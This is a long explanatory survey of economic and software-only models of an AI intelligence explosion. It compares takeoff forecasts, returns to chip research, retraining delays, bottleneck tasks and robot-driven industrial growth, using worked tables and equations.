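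Jones, the economist behind the research law, is less optimistic about early acceleration in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. For example, computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth will accelerate only after AI has automated the vast majority of these weak links. This is far more than the 13% that the simpler condition requires, and the difference comes from what happens to the tasks that people still do.

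People may keep doing some of those tasks because customers prefer it. In *Discussion of "Is automating AI research enough for a growth explosion?"* (2025), Luk, an economist at the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, comments on an earlier draft of the paper and asks whether AI can replace human company and care. If it can't, and people still want them as everything else gets cheaper, a growing share of spending will go to work that AI doesn't do. Luk also asks how to reconcile the paper's result with William Nordhaus's estimate that a singularity is about a century away.

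Even full automation wouldn't remove every bottleneck. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. However many engineers there are, they need time to find, install and test each improvement before starting on the next. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would let them do more of this work in parallel.

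In Trammell's model, the outcome depends on how quickly such tools improve. If they keep up with the growth of the AI workforce, the usual condition still holds. If they improve more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology the workforce is developing, the explosion still happens, but later. If they improve more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. The βs in the condition can't be used to tell which case applies, because in the past a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit.

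### Three types of intelligence explosion

In their Forethought paper, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill classify intelligence explosions by how many feedback loops they need. A software explosion needs only better software. An AI-technology explosion also needs AI to improve chip technology, and a full-stack explosion also needs AI and robots to build the chips.

They expect AI to automate the three loops in that order. AI companies can record their own researchers' work and use it for training, whereas chip companies' expertise often passes from one specialist to another. Chip research also needs physical experiments, which makes it harder to give AI automatic feedback. Chip production comes last because it includes mining, construction and other work that needs advanced robots.

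| Loop | Chance that it sustains acceleration alone | Chance together with the earlier loops | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 50% | 50% | 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | 65% | 75% | 6 |
| Chip production | 80% | 90% | 5 |

The 50% for software is based on the evidence about returns in the previous section. For chip technology, the paper starts from historical returns of about 5 and adjusts them down, because AI can increase only the thinking that goes into research, not the laboratories and equipment, and because returns should fall as chips approach physical limits. In the paper's view, returns will probably still stay above 1.

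The case for chip production doesn't depend much on research. If robots can build more robots and everything else a chip factory needs, twice as many robots can build twice as much. This gives a return of exactly 1, like the production term in the condition for explosive growth, and any improvement in the robots pushes it above 1. Scarce raw materials could pull it below 1, but innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past.

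These percentages are rough judgements that set aside regulation and conflict. They also aren't independent. If they were, the chance that at least one of the first two loops sustains acceleration would be 83%, and the chance that at least one of all three does would be 97%. The lower figures of 75% and 90% make sense if the same mistake, such as underestimating how quickly ideas get harder to find, could affect several loops.

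The room for growth matters because an acceleration that reaches a limit early never becomes very fast. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that chip technology could improve by about two orders of magnitude with the current type of chip and by six if it approached Landauer's limit, a physical minimum on the energy that ordinary computation uses. The estimate of five orders of magnitude for chip production assumes energy captured on Earth, and capturing all of the Sun's output would add nine more.

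They think effective compute could eventually double every day or so, about 100 times as fast as in recent years. As evidence that machinery might copy itself this quickly, they cite fruit flies, whose population, and therefore number of brains, can grow about a hundredfold in eight days. They concede that a chip may take longer to make than a fly's brain, because the chip must be able to run any program.

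The three types allow for very different takeoffs. If feedback through software and chip technology is too weak to sustain acceleration, a full-stack explosion could start at about the pace of progress between 2020 and 2024 and speed up as industry expands. Software could instead improve rapidly by three orders of magnitude, then stall until the slower loops catch up. Or software could improve by six or more orders of magnitude within months, and the resulting AI could find ways to shorten the delays in making chips before software progress slows.

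The type of explosion also affects who would control AI. A software explosion favours whoever already owns the most chips and the best algorithms, probably companies in the United States. If progress depends on better chips, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have more influence. A full-stack explosion could favour China and the Gulf states, which can expand industry quickly.

### Does chip research still have high returns?

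The βH value of 0.2 comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a study of research productivity across industries. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971, a steady 35% a year. Over the same period, research effort rose 18-fold, or nearly 7% a year. Dividing the second rate by the first gives a β of 0.2, which corresponds to returns of 5 (1/β). Research productivity fell quickly in this industry because demand for better chips attracted so much research, even though the underlying returns diminished slowly.

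The estimate depends on whose research is counted. In the working-paper version, Bloom and colleagues measure effort by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. A narrow count of semiconductor research gives an eightfold rise, which implies returns of about 7, and a broad count gives a 26-fold rise, which implies returns of about 5. Counting only Intel gives a 347-fold rise and returns of 2.6, but Intel did 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so its growth is a poor guide to the industry's.

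The 3.1 in the condition is the published version's β for the whole economy; the working paper gives 3.4. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes newer research that disputes the pattern behind these estimates and finds that companies get at least as many ideas per research dollar as before. If this research is right, the thresholds would barely change. With a βA of 1 instead of 3.1, the 13% would fall to about 12%.

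A change in βH would matter much more, and the data used to estimate βH end in 2014. Research costs since then suggest that chip progress has become harder. TechInsights' *The R&D Crisis redux* reports that the research cost of developing a new manufacturing process has grown by nearly 30% with each generation, and projects a cost of $8 billion to $10 billion for a coming one. With a β of 0.2, each doubling of transistor density should take only about 15% more research than the one before. If a generation doubles density, a 30% increase implies a β of 0.38 and returns of 2.6. If it raises density only 1.5-fold, β is 0.65 and returns are 1.5.

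This comparison probably makes returns look too low. The 30% figure includes rising wages, which Bloom and colleagues remove. It also measures one manufacturer's spending on a new process, which grows faster than the industry's total when competitors drop out, and TechInsights calls the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC the last stronghold of advanced logic chips.

Bloom and colleagues also measure transistors per chip, whereas the condition concerns computation per dollar. The two used to rise together, but the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2025) finds that growing complexity has weakened the link. Appuals' *Transistor Prices Stagnate* reports Google data showing that the cost per transistor has been flat for a decade, since the 28-nanometre generation. Hutcheson's *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* (2025) finds that transistors are now getting more expensive, because the cost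 of a given area of silicon is rising faster than the number of transistors that fit on it.

If transistors stop getting cheaper, chip designs that get more calculations out of each one can still make computation cheaper. According to the slides on Davidson's framework, computation per dollar grew by about 26% a year over the decade before 2023, even though transistor prices stagnated. If research effort kept growing by 7% a year, this implies returns to research effort of a little over 3. But specialised AI chip designs may not be able to substitute for falling transistor prices indefinitely.

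Luk tests a value of 2, and finds that the threshold for equal automation everywhere rises from 13% to about 22%. Applying the condition to other values gives:

| Returns to chip research | Equal automation everywhere | Software and chip research only | Chip research only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 17% | 20% |
| 3 | 18% | 25% | 33% |
| 2 | 22% | 33% | 50% |
| 1 | 28% | 50% | 100% |

The low thresholds therefore depend on whether chip research remains as productive as it was before 2014. Full software automation with 5% automation elsewhere is less sensitive to this, since it still gives 1.13 when the returns to chip research are only 1. However, Cunningham and colleagues' list of remaining work includes measuring the condition with economic feedback and extending their model to separate software and hardware research.

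## Delays and bottlenecks in training, factories and the wider economy

The condition for explosive growth depends on how much extra AI labour the loops produce, but not on how long they take to produce it. If each turn of a loop makes the AI workforce 10% larger, the workforce doubles in under two years when a turn takes three months, but in about 22 years when a turn takes three years.

### How long one turn takes

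Ord calls the time a feedback loop takes to complete one cycle its generation time, a term also used for populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. In AI research it ranges from seconds to decades. An AI agent can redesign its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools, in seconds. Developing a successor to EUV lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits on chips, could take decades. But the fastest loops cover only a small part of AI research. An agent that keeps rewriting its scaffold without changing the underlying model will probably soon run out of improvements.

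Training a leading model took about three months in early 2025, according to Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Fine-tuning and other changes after the main training run take much less time.

New chips take longer to have an effect. A manufacturer can start printing a new design within weeks, but Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that it takes about 12 months to make as many chips as already exist. They base this on Nvidia's AI revenue, which had been doubling every year. A company can benefit sooner if it devotes a larger share of the new chips to its biggest training run.

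Chip factories take years to build, longer than factories for simpler machines. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) uses Tesla's Shanghai car plant as a guide, because it went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. The paper estimates that, with unlimited funding, a new robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, while converting an existing Western car plant would take six to ten months. Chip factories need clean rooms and far greater precision, so these figures are a lower limit for them.

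Electricity supply grows slowly at first because it is already a large industry that needs a lot of equipment. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that electricity generation would double about four years after AI can do all human work, and double again about two years later.

Estimates of how long adoption will take vary the most. In 2023, Davidson forecast about ten years between AI that actually does 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that does nearly all of them. Binder expects a delay of only a few years, and notes that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of Jones's essay by the managing editor of the journal that published it, puts the process at a few decades.

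| Delay | Approximate length | Where takeoff models include it |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining a leading model | 3 months | AI Futures Model since 2026; Davidson and Houlden's initial speed-up and one variant of their model |
| Making as many new chips as already exist | 12 months | Full Takeoff Model, as a lag after design; GATE, where a new design improves only new chips |
| Building a factory | 6 months to more than 2 years for robots, years for chips | GATE, through the extra cost of rapid expansion; Full Takeoff Model, through its preset growth in chip spending |
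| Doubling electricity generation | 4 years, then 2 | Binder's model of an automated economy |
| Adopting AI across the economy | A few years to a few decades | Full Takeoff Model, but only in its definition of "readily" |

GATE has no adoption delay, and Potlogea and Ho list this among the sceptics' objections to it.

### Why a fixed loop time rules out infinity

Many takeoff models use differential equations, in which every improvement immediately helps to produce the next, but real improvements arrive in steps. Ord shows that whether growth can reach infinity in finite time (a vertical asymptote on a graph) depends on this difference.

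Suppose a company trains a new AI every three months. The first is twice as capable as the AI before it, the second four times as capable as the first, the third eight times as capable as the second, and so on. Capability grows 2 × 4 × 8 × 16 = 1,024-fold in one year and about 69 billion-fold in two. The improvements get larger without limit, but capability is still finite at any given date because only a finite number of improvements, each finite, have happened by then.

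Now suppose each new AI adds only one unit of capability, but each turn takes half as long as the last. The first takes three months, the second one and a half months, and the third three quarters of a month. Infinitely many turns would take six months in total, so capability would pass every finite level before the six months were over.

Ord generalises this into a theorem. If T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on are the lengths of successive turns, and ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ the improvements they bring, capability reaches infinity in finite time exactly when

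T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite.

Progress can reach a vertical asymptote only if loop times shrink fast enough for their total to stay finite, however large the improvement from each loop. If the nth loop takes 3/n months, a million loops take 43 months, but the total keeps growing without limit as more loops are added, so there is no asymptote. If the nth loop takes 3/n² months, infinitely many loops take less than five months.

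A falling doubling time is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. In the example with three-month turns, the doubling time is three months in the first turn, one and a half in the second and one in the third. It keeps falling towards zero, but capability never becomes infinite.

Chan and colleagues' software-only model shows how much a delay can matter. In their equations, better software improves the AI researchers at once, and software efficiency reaches infinity in about 19 months. The last column below keeps their values but upgrades the AI researchers only once every three months:

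| Months after full automation | Growth in software efficiency, immediate upgrades | Upgrades every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.6-fold | 2.1-fold |
| 12 | 13-fold | 5-fold |
| 18 | 1,900-fold | 18-fold |
| 24 | Infinite | 110-fold |
| 36 | Infinite | 290,000-fold |

The delay makes little difference in the first six months but an enormous difference after 18 months. Predicted durations that run until the model reaches infinity therefore depend heavily on leaving the delay out. Even with the delay, growth is still explosive by most standards, because software improves more than 1,000-fold in the third year alone.

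It belongs to a class of growth that Ord thinks modellers have neglected, which is faster than exponential but has no asymptote. In the usual equation, the growth rate of capability A is proportional to a power of A, and any power above zero leads to infinity. Ord considers a growth rate that rises only with the logarithm of A:

dA/dt = A · log A

Its solution is a double exponential. If A starts at 10, it reaches about 520 after one unit of time, 24 million after two and 10^20 after three, but it is finite at every date. A could grow this way if it were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as the others made more discoveries to learn from. In differential equations, growth that is faster than exponential but always finite occupies a narrow range between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity in finite time. With a fixed loop time, all faster-than-exponential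 growth is of this kind, and Ord considers it the default.

Measurements over a short period can't distinguish growth that reaches infinity at a finite date from growth that keeps accelerating but stays finite. If capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, a reader of the economic models might expect the first kind. Continuing the pattern for a year would raise capability about 310-fold, but capability would remain finite however long the pattern continued.

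Ord expects loop times to fall at first and then reach a minimum. Progress would accelerate while AI took over research from people, settle into a very fast exponential, and then level off as AI approached some limit. He doesn't find this reassuring, because even if AI only made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, a decade of progress would take one year.

### Retraining during a software explosion

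In an analysis for Forethought, Davidson estimates that training time makes acceleration take only about 20% longer in his median case if developers use some efficiency gains to shorten training, as in the variant of Davidson and Houlden's model. This estimate assumes that training runs have been getting shorter all along and that developers can divide the work among enough chips.

Davidson also simulates a sudden start, in which the first AI that can automate AI research has just finished a 100-day training run and software is improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025. The company uses half of its chips for research and half to keep training the AI. New algorithms make this further training more effective, but the AI already has 100 days of training with older ones, so it improves slowly at first. After 60 days, its accumulated effective training has grown by only 60%.

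| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Months to infinity without retraining | With 100-day initial run | With 30-day initial run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Part of the slowdown comes from giving up half of the chips for research. Davidson concludes that a software explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs have already shortened to a month or less, or developers can make large improvements without retraining.

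All of these simulations still reach infinity because they set no minimum time for an upgrade. Ord expects training time to stop falling at some point, which would end the acceleration. The disagreement is therefore about the last part of the explosion, and how much it matters in practice depends on how low the minimum is.

In Davidson and Houlden's median case, software efficiency doubles about every ten days at its fastest. A model that took three months to train would be about nine doublings out of date when it was finished, so its algorithms would be hundreds of times less efficient than the latest ones. Cutting the run to ten days would use up a little over three doublings of efficiency. Developers could spare those if software still has dozens of doublings left, but a hundredfold increase in pace would require training runs of about a day.

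### Tasks that hold back output

A fast loop may still do little for the economy if it improves only some of the inputs. In some kinds of production, one bad component can ruin everything else. Economists have illustrated this with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 because cold rubber seals, called O-rings, failed. Jones applies the idea to AI. A desktop computer user today has 100 million times as many transistors as a user had in the 1970s, but isn't 100 million times as productive. Average income in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, antibiotics and the internet.

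Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what would happen if some tasks became infinitely productive and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of the economy's costs, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software is about 2% of the US economy. Cognitive labour is about a third, if it earns half of all labour income.

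| σ | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited cognitive labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 2/3 | 4% | 125% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, while Davidson's best guess for the Full Takeoff Model is two thirds. (The Conversable Economist summary attributes the 19% gain to automating half of all inputs, but the formula gives 35% for a half.)

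These gains look small partly because the calculation leaves displaced workers idle. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and did them as well as the people and machines already there, those tasks would get 50% more input, and the gain at σ = 0.3 would be almost 80% instead of 19%. The true gain probably lies between these two figures, because workers would need time to retrain and many might never match experienced electricians or nurses.

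Jones and Tonetti also simulate how automation spreads. To measure past automation, they had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in several industries and estimate when machines took over each one. They infer from these estimates that in US private business, machines have improved at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. In the computer industry, the difference is 9.5 points. They then simulate the future of the whole economy using each rate.

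At the private-business rate, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. Whether machines eventually take over every task or leave 3% to people makes almost no difference for 75 years. At the computer-industry rate, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income reaches infinity shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The feedback from automation to new ideas is strong enough in this case that a simple equation without weak links would reach infinity in about 23 years, but weak links extend this to about 40 years.

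The historical estimates depend heavily on how fast automation is assumed to have been. If it was only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the advantage of machines in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Even the faster rate comes from decades when computers couldn't do research themselves. The model also treats research much as GATE does, as something the economy buys with its output, so it has no separate loop in which better software makes AI researchers cheaper.

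Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement about growth to these weak links. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor objects mainly to the assumed speed of automation and expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Even the computer-industry case in the March 2026 draft gives only about 10%.

### Robots that build robots

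Binder argues that weak links in services needn't hold back industry. For example, babysitters may remain scarce, but factories don't depend on them. To estimate how fast industry could expand, he uses the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He replaces the workers with robots and computer chips, then calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself.

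Physical output would then double about once a year, with no new technology. Americans now consume about four fifths of what they produce because there aren't enough workers to staff many more factories. An economy that could manufacture its workers could reinvest much more. If it reinvested only half of its output, doubling would take 20 months. Giving up fossil fuels would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years, but scarce minerals would have less effect because mining makes up only about 1% of output.

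Construction delays also push the doubling time above a year, though Binder finds it stays well below two. Their effect is proportionally larger when the economy grows faster. If new equipment starts work a year after the economy pays for it, a doubling time of 12 months becomes 19 months, and one of six months becomes 12. This matters for the sequel, *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, which adjusts production methods to suit robots and finds doubling times of four to eight months.

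Binder argues that if people must still do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 can move to it, so production can grow 20-fold before labour runs short. Jones and Tonetti's formula assumes that workers don't move between tasks, so it gives a gain of only 3.6-fold when machines do 95% of tasks with infinite productivity and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3. How quickly people can change jobs may therefore matter as much as how well tasks substitute for one another.

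The two sides also measure different things. Jones and Tonetti estimate GDP, which weights goods by price. If robots made a thousand times as much steel, steel would become very cheap, and most spending might go to services that people still provided. GDP could then grow modestly while factories multiplied. Physical output is the better guide to the supply of chips and robots, but the value of output determines how much money is available to buy them. Weak links in chipmaking would therefore slow an economy-wide takeoff directly, whereas those in childcare would affect it only through funding.

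Binder's annual doubling applies to an economy that already has many robots, which today's doesn't. He expects overall production to take several years to double at first, because the machine tools that make robots are scarce. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Existing suppliers of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb, could support production of about 500,000 humanoid robots a year.

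Denain and Rivière imagine that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. Building factories would take much of 2028. They consider production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Wartime experience suggests that production can grow rapidly, but not instantly. During the Second World War, US fighter production went from growing 1.25-fold a year to growing 2.8-fold a year, while the synthetic rubber industry took four years to build from almost nothing. These estimates assume that people run the expansion. Robots could speed it up by helping to build factories, but only after the first few waves of production had put enough of them to work.

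### What the delays do to each kind of model

Slow factories don't affect a software-only model, because it never adds chips. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, software doubles 24 times in about ten months, before a Western company could finish even a robot factory. If the software loop is too weak to keep accelerating, further acceleration depends on the chip and factory loops, whose lead times can postpone it by years.

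Power shortages work the same way. A company can keep running its existing chips, but it can't use new ones until it has electricity for them. Slow adoption in other industries has a weaker effect, since investors can pay for chips before most companies use the AI that runs on them.

Long training runs slow takeoff in both economy-wide and software-only models, because both depend on software research. They matter most when progress is already fast. In the Full Takeoff Model's simulations, five years before full automation, software takes 2.4 years to double, so a three-month training run causes little delay. One year before full automation, software doubles in about ten weeks, which is less time than the training run takes. A software-only model that starts at full automation begins in this fast period, so retraining affects nearly all of the takeoff it describes.

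## Why the models predict different takeoff durations

Economy-wide models predict longer takeoffs than software-only models mainly because they measure takeoff from a starting point years earlier. When two models use the same start and end points, most of the remaining difference comes from how fast software improves once AI takes over the research, and how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Adding feedback loops shortens a takeoff, but not by much unless the software loop is weak or slow.

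### The forecasts on one timeline

The table lists the models roughly in the order in which their clocks start.

| Model | Start | End | Computing power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATE | 2025, when AI can do 10% of tasks | AI can do all tasks | Grows with the investment that the planner chooses | 2034, or about 9 years |
| Full Takeoff Model | AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks | 100% | Grows with budgets, better chips and output | Median of 2.9 years |
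| METR's model | January 2026, when AI can do 25% to 50% of research tasks | 99% of research tasks | Grows along a preset path | 2032, or about 6 years |
| AI Futures Model (Lifland's settings, December 2025) | Automated coder | Superintelligence | Grows along a preset path | 43% chance of less than 3 years |
| Davidson, Halperin and colleagues | AI does all software research and 5% of other work | Infinity | Grows through chip research and output | Within 6 years |
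| Chan and colleagues | Full automation of AI research | Software improves ten times as fast as today | Fixed | About 17 months |
| Davidson and Houlden | Full automation of AI research | Three years' worth of recent AI progress | Fixed | About 60% chance within 1 year |

The date for GATE comes from AI Futures Project, which finds that the model's median settings give human-level AI in 2034.

The intervals in GATE and Davidson's model end roughly where the two fixed-compute models begin. In the Full Takeoff Model, AI research is slightly easier to automate than other work, so a software-only takeoff could begin shortly before the 100% mark. A forecast of the whole takeoff would therefore have to cover both periods, as Davidson's 2023 work for Open Philanthropy does. It predicts about three years to human-level AI and probably less than one more to superintelligence. In the median case of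 Davidson and Houlden's later model, three years of progress takes ten months, which is close to the second figure, so the economy-wide framework and the software-only model roughly agree on the period that both cover.

Some of the confusion comes from an older use of the word "takeoff". In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff as the period from human-level AI to superintelligence, and thought it could plausibly last days or weeks. Davidson chose an earlier starting point because he thought people disagreed more about the time between hugely useful AI and human-level AI.

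Davidson's interval takes years partly because people still drive most of the progress at its start, a period that software-only models leave out. *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that AI contributes more than rising human investment to software and chip research only after it has automated about 25% of cognitive tasks. The threshold for spending on chips is about 45%, and bottlenecks would raise both thresholds.

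The AI Futures Model measures takeoff from the arrival of an automated coder to superintelligence. An automated coder still relies on people for research taste, so the measured period begins before AI research is fully automated and continues afterward.

Even models with the same starting point can be hard to compare. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, software starts out improving eight times as fast as before and peaks at 9.3 times, so it never reaches the tenfold pace that Chan and colleagues use as their endpoint. Chan and colleagues' model does reach that pace, but it takes nearly 19 months to make three years of progress, compared with ten months in Davidson and Houlden's case. Which model looks faster therefore depends on the endpoint, because Chan and colleagues' software starts at today's pace. If it started eight times as fast, it would make three years of progress in a little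 over two months.

The same forecast can also sound dramatic in years of AI progress and moderate in economic terms, or the reverse. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within one year. *Takeoff speeds report* adapts this definition to compare successive doublings. Takeoff is fast if one doubling takes less than a quarter as long as the one before, and slow if it takes at least half as long. Davidson expected a couple of doublings to take a third or a quarter as long as their predecessors, which makes his takeoff "medium". No doubling since 1913 has been nearly that much shorter than the one before.

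### How far apart the easy and hard tasks are

GATE, the Full Takeoff Model and METR's model all describe the run-up to full automation, which makes their assumptions easier to compare. Each links effective compute to the share of tasks that AI can do. The table shows how much effective compute has to grow, under each model's central settings, for that share to rise from 20% to 100% (or to 99% in METR's model, where it never reaches 100%). The last column assumes that effective compute grows at a constant 13-fold a year, METR's starting rate.

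| Model | Tasks it counts | Growth needed | Years at 13-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | Cognitive | 4 orders of magnitude | 3.6 |
| GATE | All, including physical | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| METR's model | AI research | 7.4 | 6.7 |

One assumption accounts for a difference of three years before any feedback loop takes effect. Surprisingly, METR's model spreads research tasks over the widest range, even though they should be more alike than all the tasks in the economy. Part of the reason is that going from 90% to 99% of research tasks takes three of the model's 7.4 orders of magnitude.

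The 13-fold rate also shows how out of date Davidson's inputs are. At that rate, the same four orders of magnitude take less than half of the eight years he estimated, although the rate includes some help from AI and his estimate doesn't. Recent data shorten the duration in the full simulation by less, probably because AI's own contribution matters more than the starting pace by the end.

### One research law, with and without more chips

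Running the same research law with fixed and then with growing computing power can separate the effect of a model's structure from the effect of its parameter values. The settings below are illustrative and don't come from any published forecast.

Suppose AI does all the research. Research labour is then software efficiency times computing power, S × C, and experiments use computing power too. With α as the weight on labour, research effort is

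R = (S · C)^α · C^(1−α) = S^α · C

Putting this into the research law gives

growth rate of S = a · C^λ · S^(αλ−β)

With C constant, this is the fixed-compute model again, and software progress slows down if r, or αλ/β, is below 1.

Now let computing power grow at a steady rate g_C. More chips push the growth rate of S up, while harder ideas push it down, and the growth rate settles where the two cancel out:

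growth rate of S = λ · g_C / (β − αλ)

With λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.6, r is only 0.5, but software grows 0.6/(0.6 − 0.3) = 2 times as fast as computing power. If computing power doubles every year, software keeps doubling every six months. If computing power were fixed, software growth would slow towards zero.

If r is above 1, there is no such steady rate. Software progress accelerates even with a fixed number of chips, so adding chips only makes the takeoff end sooner.

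The next table shows how long effective compute (S × C) takes to rise a thousandfold after full automation. λ stays at 0.6 and α at 0.5, while r varies with β. "Growing" means computing power doubles every year. Software's initial doubling time is six months in one pair of columns and 11.4 days in the other, as in Davidson and Houlden's median case.

| r | β | Six-month start, fixed chips | Six-month start, growing chips | 11-day start, fixed chips | 11-day start, growing chips |
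|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 16.7 years | 3.3 years | 12.5 months | 8.9 months |
| 1.2 | 0.25 | 4.2 years | 2.1 years | 3.2 months | 2.9 months |
| 3 | 0.1 | 2.7 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 months | 1.9 months |

In the top row, a growing supply of chips shortens the takeoff by more than 13 years if software starts slowly. In the bottom row, with the fast start, it shortens the takeoff by only a few days, because the takeoff is over before the supply has grown by more than 12%. Including chip growth in a model therefore matters much more if returns are weak and the initial speed-up is modest than if returns are strong and the speed-up is large. Chips that AI helped to design would shorten the slow takeoffs further, but they could do little to shorten takeoffs of two or three months.

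The starting pace affects takeoff duration even more than whether the chip supply is fixed or growing. If the chip supply is fixed, starting 16 times as fast makes every takeoff one-sixteenth as long.

The same mechanism appears in the AI Futures Model. AI Futures Project finds this model less "binary" than the forecast published with AI 2027, meaning that very fast and very slow takeoffs are both less likely, and attributes the change to growing computing power. This explains the drop in very slow takeoffs, because more chips sustain progress even when the software feedback loop is weak. But more chips can't make very fast takeoffs less likely, and the project's lower estimate of how quickly research taste improves is a better explanation for that drop.

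Different values of r also explain the gap between the two calculations that run from fully automated software research to infinity. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues set r to 1, while Chan and colleagues set it to about 1.4. The lower value makes the Davidson and Halperin model take longer, even though it has more feedback loops.

GATE differs in structure because it leaves out the feedback loop in which better software speeds up research. Greenblatt, who expects a much faster takeoff, suspected that no settings in GATE could represent his views, but he was unsure because he had trouble with the website. If he is right, this disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed on the returns to research.

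### What moves the Full Takeoff Model

Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy varied each parameter from a conservative value to an aggressive one while holding the others fixed. It ranks the parameters by their effect on takeoff speed:

1. The training compute that human-level AI requires.
2. The effective FLOP gap.
3. The parallel penalty.
4. The returns to software research.
5. How much easier AI research is to automate than other work.
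6. How badly the remaining human tasks hold up research.
7. How far extra thinking time can replace a larger training run.

The ranking depends on both how the model works and how uncertain Davidson was about each parameter. Training compute comes first partly because its plausible range covers many orders of magnitude. If researchers narrowed that range, training compute would rank lower, even with the same equations.

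Epoch AI calls this a "superficial sensitivity analysis". It changes one parameter at a time, but in reality several would probably change together. For example, widening the FLOP gap by itself lengthens the takeoff but brings full automation forward. If the gap is wide because the hardest tasks are difficult to automate in every way, though, the remaining human tasks might also slow research more, and extra thinking time might not make up for a smaller training run. When the gap is seven orders of magnitude, ρ is −1.25 instead of −0.5, and thinking time can't replace training, the takeoff is longer and full automation also comes later.

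The random simulations handle this better by linking high training requirements to a wide gap and to slower growth in investment, and by assuming that spending on different parts of AI rises together. Davidson thinks he made these links too strong, which would exaggerate the share of very fast and very slow takeoffs.

The ranking leaves out some assumptions because they are part of the model's structure, such as the shape of the curve that links effective compute to automation. If full automation takes 10^39 calculations and the 20% mark stays at 10^32, the model predicts a takeoff of 8.6 years. With a curve that leaves the easiest tasks as hard as before, instead of making them easier, it predicts 11 years.

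*Takeoff speeds report* also repeats several scenarios with AI's help switched off:

| Scenario | Takeoff with AI automation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Short timeline, best guesses | 3.7 years | 16.5 years |
| Medium timeline, best guesses | 5.0 | 14.0 |
| Long timeline, best guesses | 15.7 | 63.6 |
| Medium timeline, aggressive values | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Medium timeline, conservative values | 27.0 | 46.5 |

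Removing every feedback from AI makes takeoff between 1.7 and 4.5 times as long. Changing all the parameters from their aggressive to their conservative values makes it almost 70 times as long, though this is an extreme comparison because they all move in the same direction at once. Even so, two people could use the same economy-wide model, with all its feedback loops included, and get takeoff durations that differ far more than the median forecasts of different models do.

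### What moves the software-only model

In Davidson and Houlden's model, doubling the initial speed-up makes the whole explosion twice as fast and doubles its peak pace. The returns r affect how sharply and for how long progress accelerates. A more distant ceiling prolongs the acceleration and lets software level off at a higher point.

Applying their rule to the median case, in which three years of progress takes ten months, and changing one input at a time gives:

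| Input | Low value | Time for three years of progress | High value | Time for three years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 2 times | 3.3 years | 32 times | 2.5 months |
| Returns to software research (r) | 0.6 | 49 years | 2.4 | 3.4 months |
| Distance to the ceiling | 7 years | 2.5 years | 14 years | 8.5 months |
| Effect of more labour (p) | 0.15 | 9.4 months | 0.6 | 12 months |

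The r values are well within the range that Davidson and Houlden consider plausible, yet halving r lengthens the takeoff from ten months to half a century. No company would keep the same chips for 49 years, so this result mostly shows that the assumption of fixed computing power isn't useful for a takeoff this long. With r at 0.6, the supply of chips would determine the length of the takeoff, and a model that leaves out chip supply cannot predict it.

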